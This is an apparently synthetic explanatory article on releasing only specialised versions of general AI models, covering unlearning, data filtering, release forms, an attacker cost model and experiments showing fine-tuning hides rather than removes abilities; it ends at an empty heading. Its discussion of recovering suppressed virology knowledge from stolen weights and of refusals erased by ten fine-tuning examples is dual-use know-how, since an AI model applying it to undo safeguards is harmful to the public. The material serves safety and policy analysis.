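# Restricted release of general-purpose AI models after specialised fine-tuning

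## What restricted release after specialisation is

Restricted release after specialisation is a way for a developer to sell or share part of what an AI model can do while keeping the rest back. The developer first trains a general-purpose model, which learns from broad data and can do many unrelated tasks, and keeps it on machines the developer controls. It then trains a specialised version from that model and releases only that version, on limited terms. For example, it may release the version only to customers whose identity it has checked, or only through a service it runs. Whether the restriction holds depends on what people can later do with the released version, which depends on how the developer made it.

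Suppose a company owns a general model that can write code, summarise case law and discuss viruses at the level of a graduate student. The company wants to sell drug firms an assistant for medicinal chemistry, the design of small molecules as medicines. The assistant should propose compounds and identify their flaws. The company wants virology knowledge left out, because it fears that somebody could use that knowledge to make a pathogen more dangerous. The general model stays on the company's servers.

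### How a general model becomes a specialised one

A general-purpose AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights determine the model's output for any given input, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains in its report on openly available models. During training, the model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

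In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage, and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. The invented company's model learned virology from textbooks and journal articles in its pretraining text, although nobody at the company set out to teach it.

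Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images or, here, chemistry problems. It costs far less than pretraining, so the developer can afford to specialise the model, and anyone else who gets hold of the weights can afford to re-specialise it.

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. A weight matrix of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million numbers. If the change to that matrix is the product of a 10,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 10,000 matrix, training has to set only 160,000 numbers. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable values by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. However, the general model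 remains intact under the adapter, which is a problem for restricted release. If the company shipped its assistant as general weights plus a chemistry adapter, a customer could remove the adapter and regain the general model's virology capabilities.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The company could use distillation to build a small chemistry assistant from its large general model. A customer could also use it to copy the assistant by training another model on the assistant's answers.

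Developers who want only a chemistry model start from a general one mostly because specialised models are now typically made by fine-tuning general ones, as *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) observes. The paper also gives some evidence that the broad stage of training can be necessary. In its experiment, small networks learned to tell whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of bits was odd or even. The hard version of the task combined four easier versions and covered sixteen positions. Of 40 networks trained on a mix that included the easier versions, 27 mastered the hard one, but none of the 40 trained on the hard version alone did so within two billion samples. The paper calls the task fairly contrived and adds that a self-driving car doesn't need training on general text, so whether medicinal chemistry needs it remains a guess.

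### Narrowing and the permissive variant

Specialisation can remove abilities or unlock them. Narrowing is specialisation meant to leave a model able to do only its intended job, as with the chemistry assistant. A permissive variant is a specialised model that refuses less, or does more, in one field for approved users. OpenAI's cyber models are permissive variants, and OpenAI offered the first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security specialists (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The invented company might also build a toxicology model for a handful of laboratories it has checked, which would discuss in detail how compounds poison people where the general model declines.

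The two products need different kinds of protection. The chemistry assistant should lack dangerous virology knowledge, so its protection has to be in the weights and depends on how hard it would be to restore that knowledge. If that would be very hard, the company can be fairly relaxed about who holds a copy, at least with regard to virology. The toxicology model is meant to contain dangerous knowledge, so making its weights hard to modify would not help, because a thief could use the model as it is. The company has to protect it with identity checks, monitoring and locks on the servers. The company could also remove virology and loosen the restrictions on toxicology in a single model, which would then need both kinds of protection.

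### Absent, suppressed, or behind a check

If a customer asks the chemistry assistant how a certain virus enters a cell and gets no useful answer, there could be several quite different reasons.

The knowledge may be absent from the weights, either because the developer left the material out of pretraining (data filtering) or because later training removed it. The model would then have to learn it from data. The knowledge may instead be suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but does not show in normal use. Teaching a model to refuse usually has this effect. Or the knowledge may be fully usable but behind an access check, such as a filter that blocks virology questions from customers without clearance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* distinguishes safeguards built into a model from those placed around it, and notes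 that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch off the ones around it.

It is hard to distinguish the absence of knowledge in a model from its suppression. Unlearning is training, done after pretraining, that is meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, sorts unlearning methods by intention. Some are meant to remove the knowledge, for example by running the usual training step in reverse on the unwanted text so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Others are meant only to suppress it, and train the model to answer "I don't know". However, the review also reports growing evidence that many removal methods behave like suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a state in between, in which the knowledge is weaker and partly recoverable, so absence is better seen as one end of a scale.

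Observing a model's answers is also not enough to place it on that scale. Ren and colleagues give a formal target for unlearning. Let *p\** be the output distribution (the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers) of a model retrained without the unwanted data, and *p_u* that of the model after unlearning; the goal is to minimise the distance *D*(*p_u*, *p\**). This target compares only outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a small language model was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a twin on the English alone. The bilingual model was then trained to imitate the English-only twin, on both Korean and English text, until the two gave almost identical outputs. When both were fine-tuned on Korean, the once-bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random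 weights and was trained only to imitate the twin, learned Korean about as slowly as the twin did. The models were small and Korean is not hazardous knowledge, but one clear case is enough to show that matching outputs do not establish that knowledge has been removed.

Those models differed in their recovery cost, which is the data, computing and skill needed to bring back a removed or suppressed capability. Tamper resistance is how high that cost stays for someone who has the weights. Both are limited, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards on any model, Casper and colleagues write, so a defence can at best make this onerous. Even a model trained without any virology texts could learn the subject if it were fine-tuned on them.

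Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, show how researchers can measure this. They pretrained models on a body of text with its most medical documents removed. They then counted how many tokens of PubMed, a store of biomedical literature, each model needed in fine-tuning to predict unseen PubMed text as well as a model trained on all the documents. A model of about a billion weights with filtering as its only defence needed roughly 100,000 tokens, compared with about 20 billion used in pretraining. This low figure needs careful interpretation, because a model can get better at predicting medical prose partly by picking up its style, without becoming much use to a doctor. The token count also leaves out the skill of the person doing the training and the difficulty of finding the data, which is minimal for ordinary medicine but may be considerable for dangerous virology.

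### The forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Later publications divide this scale further. The *International AI Safety Report* adds a separate level for services that let customers fine-tune a model without receiving the model itself, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes downloads open to anyone from gated ones. The table starts at the first level where outsiders can use the model. An API, listed in the second row, lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers.

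| Form of release | What the user can change | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted application | The wording of requests | Accounts, features, the model itself |
| API | Requests, and the software around the model | The same, but not answers the user has saved |
| API with fine-tuning | Also the model's behaviour, through training data the user supplies | The customised copy and the fine-tuning service |
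| Gated download of weights | Everything in the weights | Future downloads and permission to use, but not existing copies |
| Open download of weights | Everything in the weights | The official download page |
| Fully open: weights, code and training data | The weights, and the recipe for building the model again | The official download page |

Vetted access limits use to people or organisations the developer has checked. A developer can add such checks to a hosted service, an API or a gated download, so vetted access has no separate row in the table. In a staged release, the developer widens access over time, moving the model down the table.

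The largest difference is between the API rows and the downloads. Through an API, the developer can enforce its rules, watch for misuse and revoke access, an arrangement that Shevlane named structured access, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it. The developer loses this control once people can download the model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) that was drawing over three million downloads a month. Taking a model off the main hosting sites slows its spread and stops many casual users, but it does not remove copies people have already stored. Some copies also never pass through such a site. NTIA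 cites the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

Access checks run on the developer's server, so they no longer apply once someone downloads the model's weights. If a filter was the only thing keeping customers from the model's virology knowledge, releasing the weights makes that knowledge available. Fine-tuning through an API is an awkward case of hosted access, because customers change the model's behaviour without ever seeing its weights. The developer can at least inspect the training data and delete the fine-tuned model.

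### Leakage, reuse and further fine-tuning

A restriction can fail in more than one way, and holding up against one kind of failure says little about the others.

Leakage means that the weights, or the use of the model, reach people the developer did not approve. If someone shares a password, the company can close the account. Stolen weights are far worse, and the *International AI Safety Report* compares their theft to an open-weight release, potentially without any of the mitigations. If the chemistry assistant contains no virology knowledge, its theft does little harm beyond the company's financial loss. If that knowledge is only suppressed, the thief can work to recover the general model's virology knowledge. The toxicology model would be dangerous immediately.

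Reuse means using a released model or its outputs for purposes other than those it was released for, which even an authorised user can do. A licensed drug firm could use the assistant to develop poisons instead of medicines, which would require its chemistry knowledge but not the missing virology. The firm could also save the assistant's answers and distil its own model from them. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a student model starting from random weights would learn the chemistry but not any suppressed virology. But the firm would do better to start from a capable open-weight model, which may already have plenty of virology knowledge.

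Further fine-tuning means training the released model again, whether on stolen weights, on a lawful download or through an API, and it need not be an attack. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes unlearning in which some of the model's neurons learn to suppress the target knowledge while that knowledge stays in place. Its tests include a user who retrains the model on unrelated data with no ill intent. For example, a drug firm might fine-tune the model on its laboratory records to improve the model's chemistry, and in doing so disturb whatever was suppressing the virology knowledge. Nobody at the firm would notice, because they would have no reason to ask the model about viruses.

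## The arguments for releasing only narrow versions

If a drug firm accidentally revived the assistant's virology knowledge, it would at least have started with a model that did not show that knowledge. If the developer had sold its general model instead, the firm would have had the knowledge from the first day. The case for narrow release builds on this difference and has four premises: products don't need all the general ability that went into making them, a specialised model loses abilities its job doesn't need, a model without those abilities can do less harm, and the developer can keep the general model to itself.

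Most of the writers behind these premises were worried about AI systems escaping human control. Restricted release mainly defends against people who misuse AI, so their arguments may be weaker when the threat is, for example, someone stealing the model.

### General research, narrow products

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictures advanced AI as a collection of services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. Building a new service is itself a task, and as AI takes over more of that work, developers could produce a system for almost any job on request. In this picture, general intelligence is the capacity to produce such systems, and no single product needs to have it.

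Some of his reasons for separating development from products are ordinary engineering ones. A translation service does not need the machinery that builds AI systems. Developers can use far more computing than any one translation would justify, and they can pool experience from many copies in use, as a maker of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. A stable product with a set purpose is also easier to test thoroughly before release. This last reason matters most for restricted release, because testers can list the jobs of a chemistry assistant but not everything that somebody might try with a general model.

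Buyers may want models with general skills rather than narrow ones. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that employers prize people with broad abilities, such as chief executives and researchers who know several fields. A factory owner would rather not buy new robots every time the product changes. One assistant that handles email, scheduling and travel is easier to manage than a separate assistant for each.

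Carlsmith also provides much of the counterargument. A phone's camera is worse than the best separate camera because a manufacturer can improve a specialised device further, and human economies also reward specialisation. Farmers have a wide range of skills, but automated farming doesn't need robots with all of them. Restricted release also requires much less specialisation than replacing general models with specialist ones. The hypothetical company could sell a model that is general in most respects and lacks only virology. Most medicinal chemists wouldn't need that knowledge, although firms designing antiviral drugs certainly would.

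However, a developer that narrows its products may lose customers to one that doesn't. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to make leading systems more capable, so that any safety strategy based on limiting capability risks becoming obsolete. Narrow release therefore looks easiest to sustain where buyers want one job done well, or where competitors accept the same limits.

### What specialisation leaves out

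Drexler argues that specialising a system removes its other abilities. His argument concerns optimisation, the process of adjusting a system to score as well as possible on some measure. He observes that a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. Every extra ability in an AI system uses capacity and training time and adds to running costs. If the developer's measure penalises resource use, training will tend to exclude abilities that do not help with the task. The developer can even set the penalty higher than the real price of computing to make the system narrower.

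Whether training for one task produces a narrow model depends on how heavily the developer penalises resource use. Suppose the developer scores a model by its performance on chemistry minus some multiple of the resources it uses. If the multiple is large, the best model is a small one with no room for virology. If it is zero, nothing in the score favours dropping virology. Ordinary fine-tuning is close to the second case, because the model has as many weights afterwards as before, and keeping the virology it already contains takes no extra resources. Drexler's argument is therefore a good reason to expect narrowness in a small system built for one job, but a much weaker reason to expect it in a large general model after fine-tuning. His report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, when it was still natural to think of AI as a separate system for each task.

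He also argues that information absent from everything a system receives, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. A system can infer some things it was never given, but only within limits. Nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. This supports leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, likewise describes careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model. This expert judgement compares filtering only with the other safeguards available now, so it does not show that filtering is hard to undo.

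Drexler's favourite example, translation, shows why his argument gives only limited support for releasing narrow versions. He thinks a translator would improve with deep knowledge of chemistry, engineering, psychology and history, and he would let it learn all of them. He considers it safe because it only turns one text into another. This reasonably addresses the fear that the translator will make plans of its own, but it doesn't protect against a thief, who can retrain the translator for another task and use the chemistry in its weights.

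Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, mention two ways to make a narrow system: train it on a limited dataset for a specific task, or distil it from a general model. Distillation suits a developer that already has a general model, provided the student model starts from random weights so that it does not inherit the general model's suppressed knowledge of virology. But the student may lack some of the broad competence that made the general model worth specialising. Carlsmith thinks general training may be necessary for jobs where direct training data is scarce, such as designing a good railway system.

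### Why a narrow system should do less harm

Carlsmith imagines a system that is skilled at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. It seems much less dangerous than a system that can do all of these, and about as useful for curing cancer. Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument more formally. They divide agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, into three parts: the actions open to a system, its drive towards some outcomes over others, and its intelligence, meaning knowledge and the ability to reason with it. In their account, an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so weakening any one reduces the risk. Narrowing limits the system's intelligence to one field. The developer can also limit its actions, for example to driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot.

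According to BABL AI's *Singapore Consensus Outlines Global Roadmap for AI Safety Research*, the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus described artificial general intelligence as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. It suggested that designers reduce risk by limiting one or more of these. A developer could therefore limit a system's generality without making it less autonomous.

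This reasoning also applies to misuse when a developer provides cyber tools. Suppose a general model could help people both break into computers and develop biological weapons. The developer could instead give security staff a version that is useful only for software engineering and cybersecurity. A criminal who obtained this version could still use it to attack computers, but not to develop biological weapons. The developer might make such a tool by distillation or unlearning, or by training it to refuse other requests. Refusals are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and this is a reason to prefer distillation or unlearning. But those methods also have to leave the tool good enough for defenders to want it.

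Restricting a model to one field does not prevent harm within that field. Carlsmith warns that a specialised system could still be very dangerous, since one that is good at hacking might copy itself onto many computers and one that is good at science might design a new virus. A narrow product is therefore not necessarily safe, and its developer also has to consider what it could do within its specialism.

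Several narrow systems may also combine into a general one. Carlsmith notes that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can act as a general agent, and Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow systems could collude. Drexler is less worried. He wants complex services to emerge from combinations of simpler ones, including services that coordinate the rest, and he considers collusion fragile and easy to disrupt. He also points out that a component cannot pass on information it doesn't have. If none of the company's products contains virology knowledge, connecting them will not by itself produce it.

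That reply works as long as the company chooses all the components. But a customer can connect the chemistry assistant to someone else's open-weight model, which may know virology and be able to plan a long project. The restriction then keeps only the company's own virology knowledge out of the combined system, and the chemistry assistant still does everything it was sold to do.

### When helpful and harmful knowledge overlap

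Narrowing works best when customers don't need the dangerous knowledge, but they often do. A chemist who wants to make a medicine less toxic has to understand what makes it toxic, and someone else can use the same understanding to make a poison.

Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that no amount of information about how to do something gives users enough for good purposes but too little for bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose answers were often offensive. Because of this, the researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was also imprecise. The company at first shared only smaller versions, which it thought less open to misuse, but these were generally worse at everything.

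He proposes that developers stop treating the model only as information and lend it out as a tool. Under structured access, people use an AI system through an interaction that the developer controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the system or building their own version. A developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the text in and refuse access to anyone who wants the model for diagnosis. The second option would let people with other medical uses still benefit from the model.

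In an early example, OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it banned, such as spam, and those it would judge case by case, such as writing social media posts. Businesses could also build narrow applications on top of the general model. In one of Shevlane's examples, the application places each user's question after a few sample exchanges in which the chatbot answers questions about mathematics and declines one about politics. The user gets a mathematics tutor while the general model stays on OpenAI's servers. How well this keeps the application narrow depends on the prompt and the monitoring, but the developer can watch for abuse and tighten the rules.

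A large part of the appeal is that developers can narrow or withdraw a hosted model later. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time people can see a technology's effects, it is too late to reverse them.

Structured access is possible for software that runs on a customer's own machine, but Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle. He says a developer can distil the model into a smaller, simpler one that is less suited to fine-tuning, add weights that spoil its performance if someone changes them, or encrypt the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. But controls that limit who can run the software, such as licence keys, are likely to be less secure than checks on a server, so the overlap problem is mainly an argument for hosting.

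Restricted release gives the developer a lot of power. With GPT-3, OpenAI decided by itself which applications to allow. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also doubts that open release spreads power as widely as people assume. It lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and people who already have power may gain most. An employee, for example, cannot use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss. These are fair points about open release, but making a developer's private decisions accountable would still require the outside rules he proposes.

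### The general model upstream

A company that releases only a narrow model still has the general one, which someone might steal. Supporters of narrow release can reply that it keeps this danger from growing. The company would have to guard its general model anyway, and selling a separate chemistry model puts no more copies of the general one into circulation. A few of the company's own data centres are also easier to secure than every customer's computers. This reply fails if the product contains the general weights, as it would if the company shipped them with a removable chemistry adapter.

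Good security at one company also cannot stop others from building something similar. Drexler expects the capacity for AI research and development to spread widely, "beyond any 'box'". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the capability. It concludes that once weights are public, society cannot rely on prevention alone and also needs to become more resilient to misuse. A developer may therefore gain time by keeping a general model private, but how much depends partly on what other developers publish.

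### What an attacker would have to pay

A small cost model brings these objections together. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any of the works above. Suppose an attacker wants an AI system that can give a certain level of help with virology. There are four routes:

- steal the company's weights and, if necessary, restore the missing capability, at cost *S*;
- copy the released model by training another on its outputs, then teach the copy whatever is missing, at cost *C*;
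- adapt an open-weight model, at cost *O*;
- train a model from scratch, at cost *T*.

The restriction stops an attacker with budget *B* only if

*B* < min(*S*, *C*, *O*, *T*).

The attacker's budget has to be smaller than the cost of the cheapest route. That cost includes computing, data and skilled help, all expressed in money.

An attacker who chooses theft can steal the chemistry assistant and restore its virology, or steal the better-guarded general model and restore nothing. If stealing the assistant costs $0.3 million, restoring its virology costs $0.1 million, and stealing the general model costs $4 million, then the assistant is the cheaper target and *S* is $0.4 million. The table shows what happens when the company makes restoration much harder, and then when another developer publishes a better open-weight model.

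| Route | At first | After restoration becomes harder | After a better open-weight model appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal weights and restore | $0.4m | $4m | $4m |
| Copy through outputs | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| Adapt an open-weight model | $2m | $2m | $0.6m |
| Train from scratch | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| **Cheapest route** | **$0.4m** | **$2m** | **$0.6m** |

At first, an attacker with $1 million can afford to steal the assistant and restore its virology capabilities. The company then improves its methods, raising the cost of restoration from $0.1 million to $5 million. Stealing and restoring the assistant now costs $5.3 million, more than the $4 million it costs to steal the general model. The cheapest route is now to adapt an open-weight model for $2 million, so the attacker can no longer afford any of the three.

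The company has made restoration fifty times as expensive, but the cheapest route costs only five times as much as before. Theft costs $0.3 million, so the route through the assistant reaches the open-weight price of $2 million once restoration costs $1.7 million. Raising the cost of restoration further does not make the cheapest route more expensive, so most of the improvement has no effect on this attacker. The company could now even publish the assistant's weights without making virology help cheaper to obtain, because an attacker who got them for free would still have to pay $5 million for restoration. Before the improvement, publishing them would have cut the cost of the cheapest route from $0.4 million to $0.1 million.

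Then the better open-weight model appears, and adapting it costs $0.6 million. The attacker with $1 million can succeed again, although the company's own model is as hard to steal and restore as before. The company does not directly control the cost of adapting the open-weight model. It also cannot know that cost exactly, so it may reasonably pay for some extra protection in case the cost is higher than it appears.

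The costs are different for the toxicology model, which the company deliberately trained to discuss poisons. A thief would have nothing to restore, so stealing it costs just $0.3 million if its servers are as easy to break into as the assistant's. Copying could be cheaper still, because the model's answers contain the knowledge the attacker wants. If an approved user could copy enough of it for $0.2 million, better server security would not make the cheapest attack more expensive. Shevlane suggests limiting how many questions each user can ask, which would raise the cost of copying. Once copying cost more than $0.3 million, theft would become the cheapest attack, and better server security would start to help.

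## Experiments on whether specialised training removes other abilities

How hard it is to restore the chemistry assistant's virology knowledge depends on how much of it specialisation leaves in the weights. Researchers have studied this by fine-tuning, pruning or distilling a model for one job and then testing it for abilities the job doesn't need. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to hide many more abilities than it removes. Long or forceful training does destroy some knowledge, but the developer has little control over which knowledge is lost.

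### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning deletes an ability or only changes how the model uses it. This is hard to establish with a commercial language model because nobody knows exactly what it could do before fine-tuning, so the researchers built small models whose abilities they had chosen. In the main experiment, a model first learned to count how often the letters a, b or c appeared in a string, along with some other tasks. Fine-tuning then taught it to count only b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

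Models that had rarely been trained to count b in pretraining tended to take this shortcut, keeping the old procedure and learning a small correction on top of it, which the paper calls a wrapper. Their answers no longer gave the number of a's, but they kept the ability to count them. When the researchers deleted just 5 to 15 neurons, the network's small computing units, the old skill came back and the new one got worse. They also trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, which could often still find the number of a's from a model's internal values.

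The team then fine-tuned the models to count a again. Models that had been trained often on counting b during pretraining needed 100 to 1,000 training steps, and those that had rarely been trained on it needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had originally learned to count only b needed 4,500. Compared with that model, the first group saved most of the steps and the second group saved only about a third.

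A more realistic experiment used models that write simple stories. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and one method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps the shares were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The measurements were noisy (under another method the share went from 88% to 50% and then to 75%), so the evidence that the fine-tuned model had a head start is stronger than the evidence for how large it was.

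The gentlest method in that experiment filtered the twists out of the fine-tuning data, but at least 44% of the stories generated after fine-tuning still had one. This method is probably the closest match to the chemistry assistant's case, because the assistant's fine-tuning data would contain no virology.

The wrapper account has limits. At a higher learning rate, where each training step changes the weights more, the probe sometimes found less of the old skill. The models were also tiny by current standards. The finding has nevertheless been influential, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper on filtering pretraining data, opens with a quotation of it.

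Studies of larger models are consistent with this account. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) compared the weights of LLaMA3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta, before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions. Fine-tuning mainly strengthened patterns that already dominated the weights and left the rest largely unchanged. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) examined three models that different developers had fine-tuned from LLaMA-2-13B, and found that fine-tuning mostly reused the original model's internal channels for each ability. This evidence is weaker than a recovery test, because similar internal structure doesn't show how much training would restore a missing ability.

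### What test scores lose

Other research seems to show that specialised training does remove other abilities. Fine-tuned models often do worse on tasks outside their new specialism, sometimes much worse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested whether specialising Llama-2-7B in programming or mathematics removed other abilities. They trained the model on either up to 20 billion tokens of raw material (continued pretraining) or a smaller set of questions with answers. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with low-rank adapters. An adapter's rank (the 8 in the earlier matrix example) limits how much the adapter can change the model. The table gives the specialised models' average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where guessing would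 score about 0.33.

| Specialised training | Full fine-tuning | Low-rank adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, continued pretraining | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Programming, questions with answers | 0.414 | 0.509 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| Mathematics, questions with answers | 0.559 | 0.567 |

The adapters preserved much more general ability than full fine-tuning when the model was trained on programming, but made little difference for mathematics. Training on raw mathematical text caused the least forgetting, because that text is mostly English sentences and so resembles the model's earlier training data. The adapters also learned less. After 20 billion tokens of code, the model with the best adapter solved about 22% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 26% for full fine-tuning.

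*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that models trained with low-rank adapters kept more of their general language ability than fully fine-tuned models that fitted the new task equally well, so learning less doesn't fully explain why adapters forget less. At high learning rates, though, the adapted models could forget more than the fully fine-tuned ones. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found substantial forgetting with ordinary adapters, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model reduced the loss by roughly 4 percentage points.

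These researchers treat forgetting as damage, but a developer who wants a narrow model would welcome some of it. Full fine-tuning on very different data looks like the best way to cause forgetting. However, the lower scores in the table are for common sense and basic science, which a chemistry assistant needs, and nothing in the training makes the model forget virology in particular. A low score also doesn't show whether the model has lost an ability or just stopped using it.

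### How an ability can vanish from scores and stay in the weights

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used invented biographies to distinguish between the two possibilities. Their model learned facts about 100,000 fictitious people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then learned to answer questions about them. They then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this training, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

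To measure how much knowledge the model had kept, they took copies of it from different stages of training, retrained each on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining did not include the answers to the test questions, so a copy could do well only if it still stored them. After retraining, accuracy was nearly 100% for the copy from step 150 and 96% for the copy from the end of training on the new people. Without retraining, the final model scored about 20%, so an ordinary test would have suggested that it had lost most of its knowledge, although it had lost very little.

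The same result is worrying for the chemistry assistant. Somebody trying to restore its virology knowledge would need some virology material to retrain it, but might get back knowledge that this material didn't contain.

Learned refusals can disappear just as quickly. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples, and its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Another ten examples brought the score back to about 99%.

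*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how a model can lose facts and then recover them. Suppose a model scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. When asked where Anna lives, it gives Boston 5, Denver 3 and Paris 1, so it correctly answers Boston. Somebody then fine-tunes it on facts about new people who all live in Europe. Early in this training, the model learns that the new answers are all European cities, which raises those cities' scores for everyone, including Anna. If Paris gains 6 points, it has 7 and beats Boston. The model now gives the wrong city for Anna and most other Americans, so its test score collapses. But Boston is still ahead of Denver, and subtracting the 6 points from Paris would make the answer right again.

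The paper writes the change in the scores for an old fact *a*, after *t* steps of fine-tuning, as

*z_a*(*t*) − *z_a*(0) = *c*(*t*) + *v_a*(*t*).

Here *c*(*t*) is the average change for all old facts of the same kind, such as home towns, and *v_a*(*t*) is the remaining change, specific to that fact. In the example, *c*(*t*) adds 6 to Paris's score. If *v_a*(*t*) also lowered Boston's score by 3, Denver would have the highest score even without the shared change, and the model would have lost the fact in a more serious sense.

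Palit and colleagues tested this on a small language model trained on fictitious biographies. When they subtracted the shared change from the scores, the collapse disappeared and only a slow decline remained. The old facts also partly returned during ordinary fine-tuning on new facts alone. The researchers attribute this recovery to a layer that rescales the model's internal values to a fixed size, so a large shared change leaves less room for the details that distinguish one person from another. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shared change interferes, and further training reduces it. The old facts then reappear, but slowly erode as training continues.

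The team repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model with about a billion weights. The old facts came back during training when the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, but stayed hidden when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. The paper's explanation is that the type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer, so the shared change remains useful and training never reverses it. But the researchers could restore most of the old facts by removing a single component from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

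Medicinal chemistry has many regularities, so the assistant would probably resemble the second case. Its virology knowledge could stay hidden throughout the company's fine-tuning and still be there at the end. This conclusion is extrapolated from results on simple facts in one small language model, and Palit and colleagues expect spontaneous recovery to be weaker with real data.

Other researchers have developed ways to restore abilities that models lose during fine-tuning. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a method that needs only the original and fine-tuned weights, with no data or further training. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment that averaged the weights of an image model fine-tuned on one collection of bird pictures with those of the original model. On one measure, averaging raised the fine-tuned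 model's score on a different collection from 71.6 to 82.3 and its score on the first collection from 91.1 to 91.5.

Such repairs are of little use to a thief, because they require the original model, which already has the missing abilities. Averaging also restores part of the original model, so it can't show what the specialised version had kept. Palit and colleagues' experiment is more informative because they left most of the fine-tuning in place and the model still recovered the old facts.

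*HyperRepair* (2026) uses a separate network that learns from repairs to other specialised models and generates a small add-on for a new one. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average general score and kept 99.5% of their specialist score. Some of that general ability may come from the add-on, so this too is only indirect evidence of what general ability remained after fine-tuning. Even so, a specialised model's poor general performance may be easy for a developer to fix.

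### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

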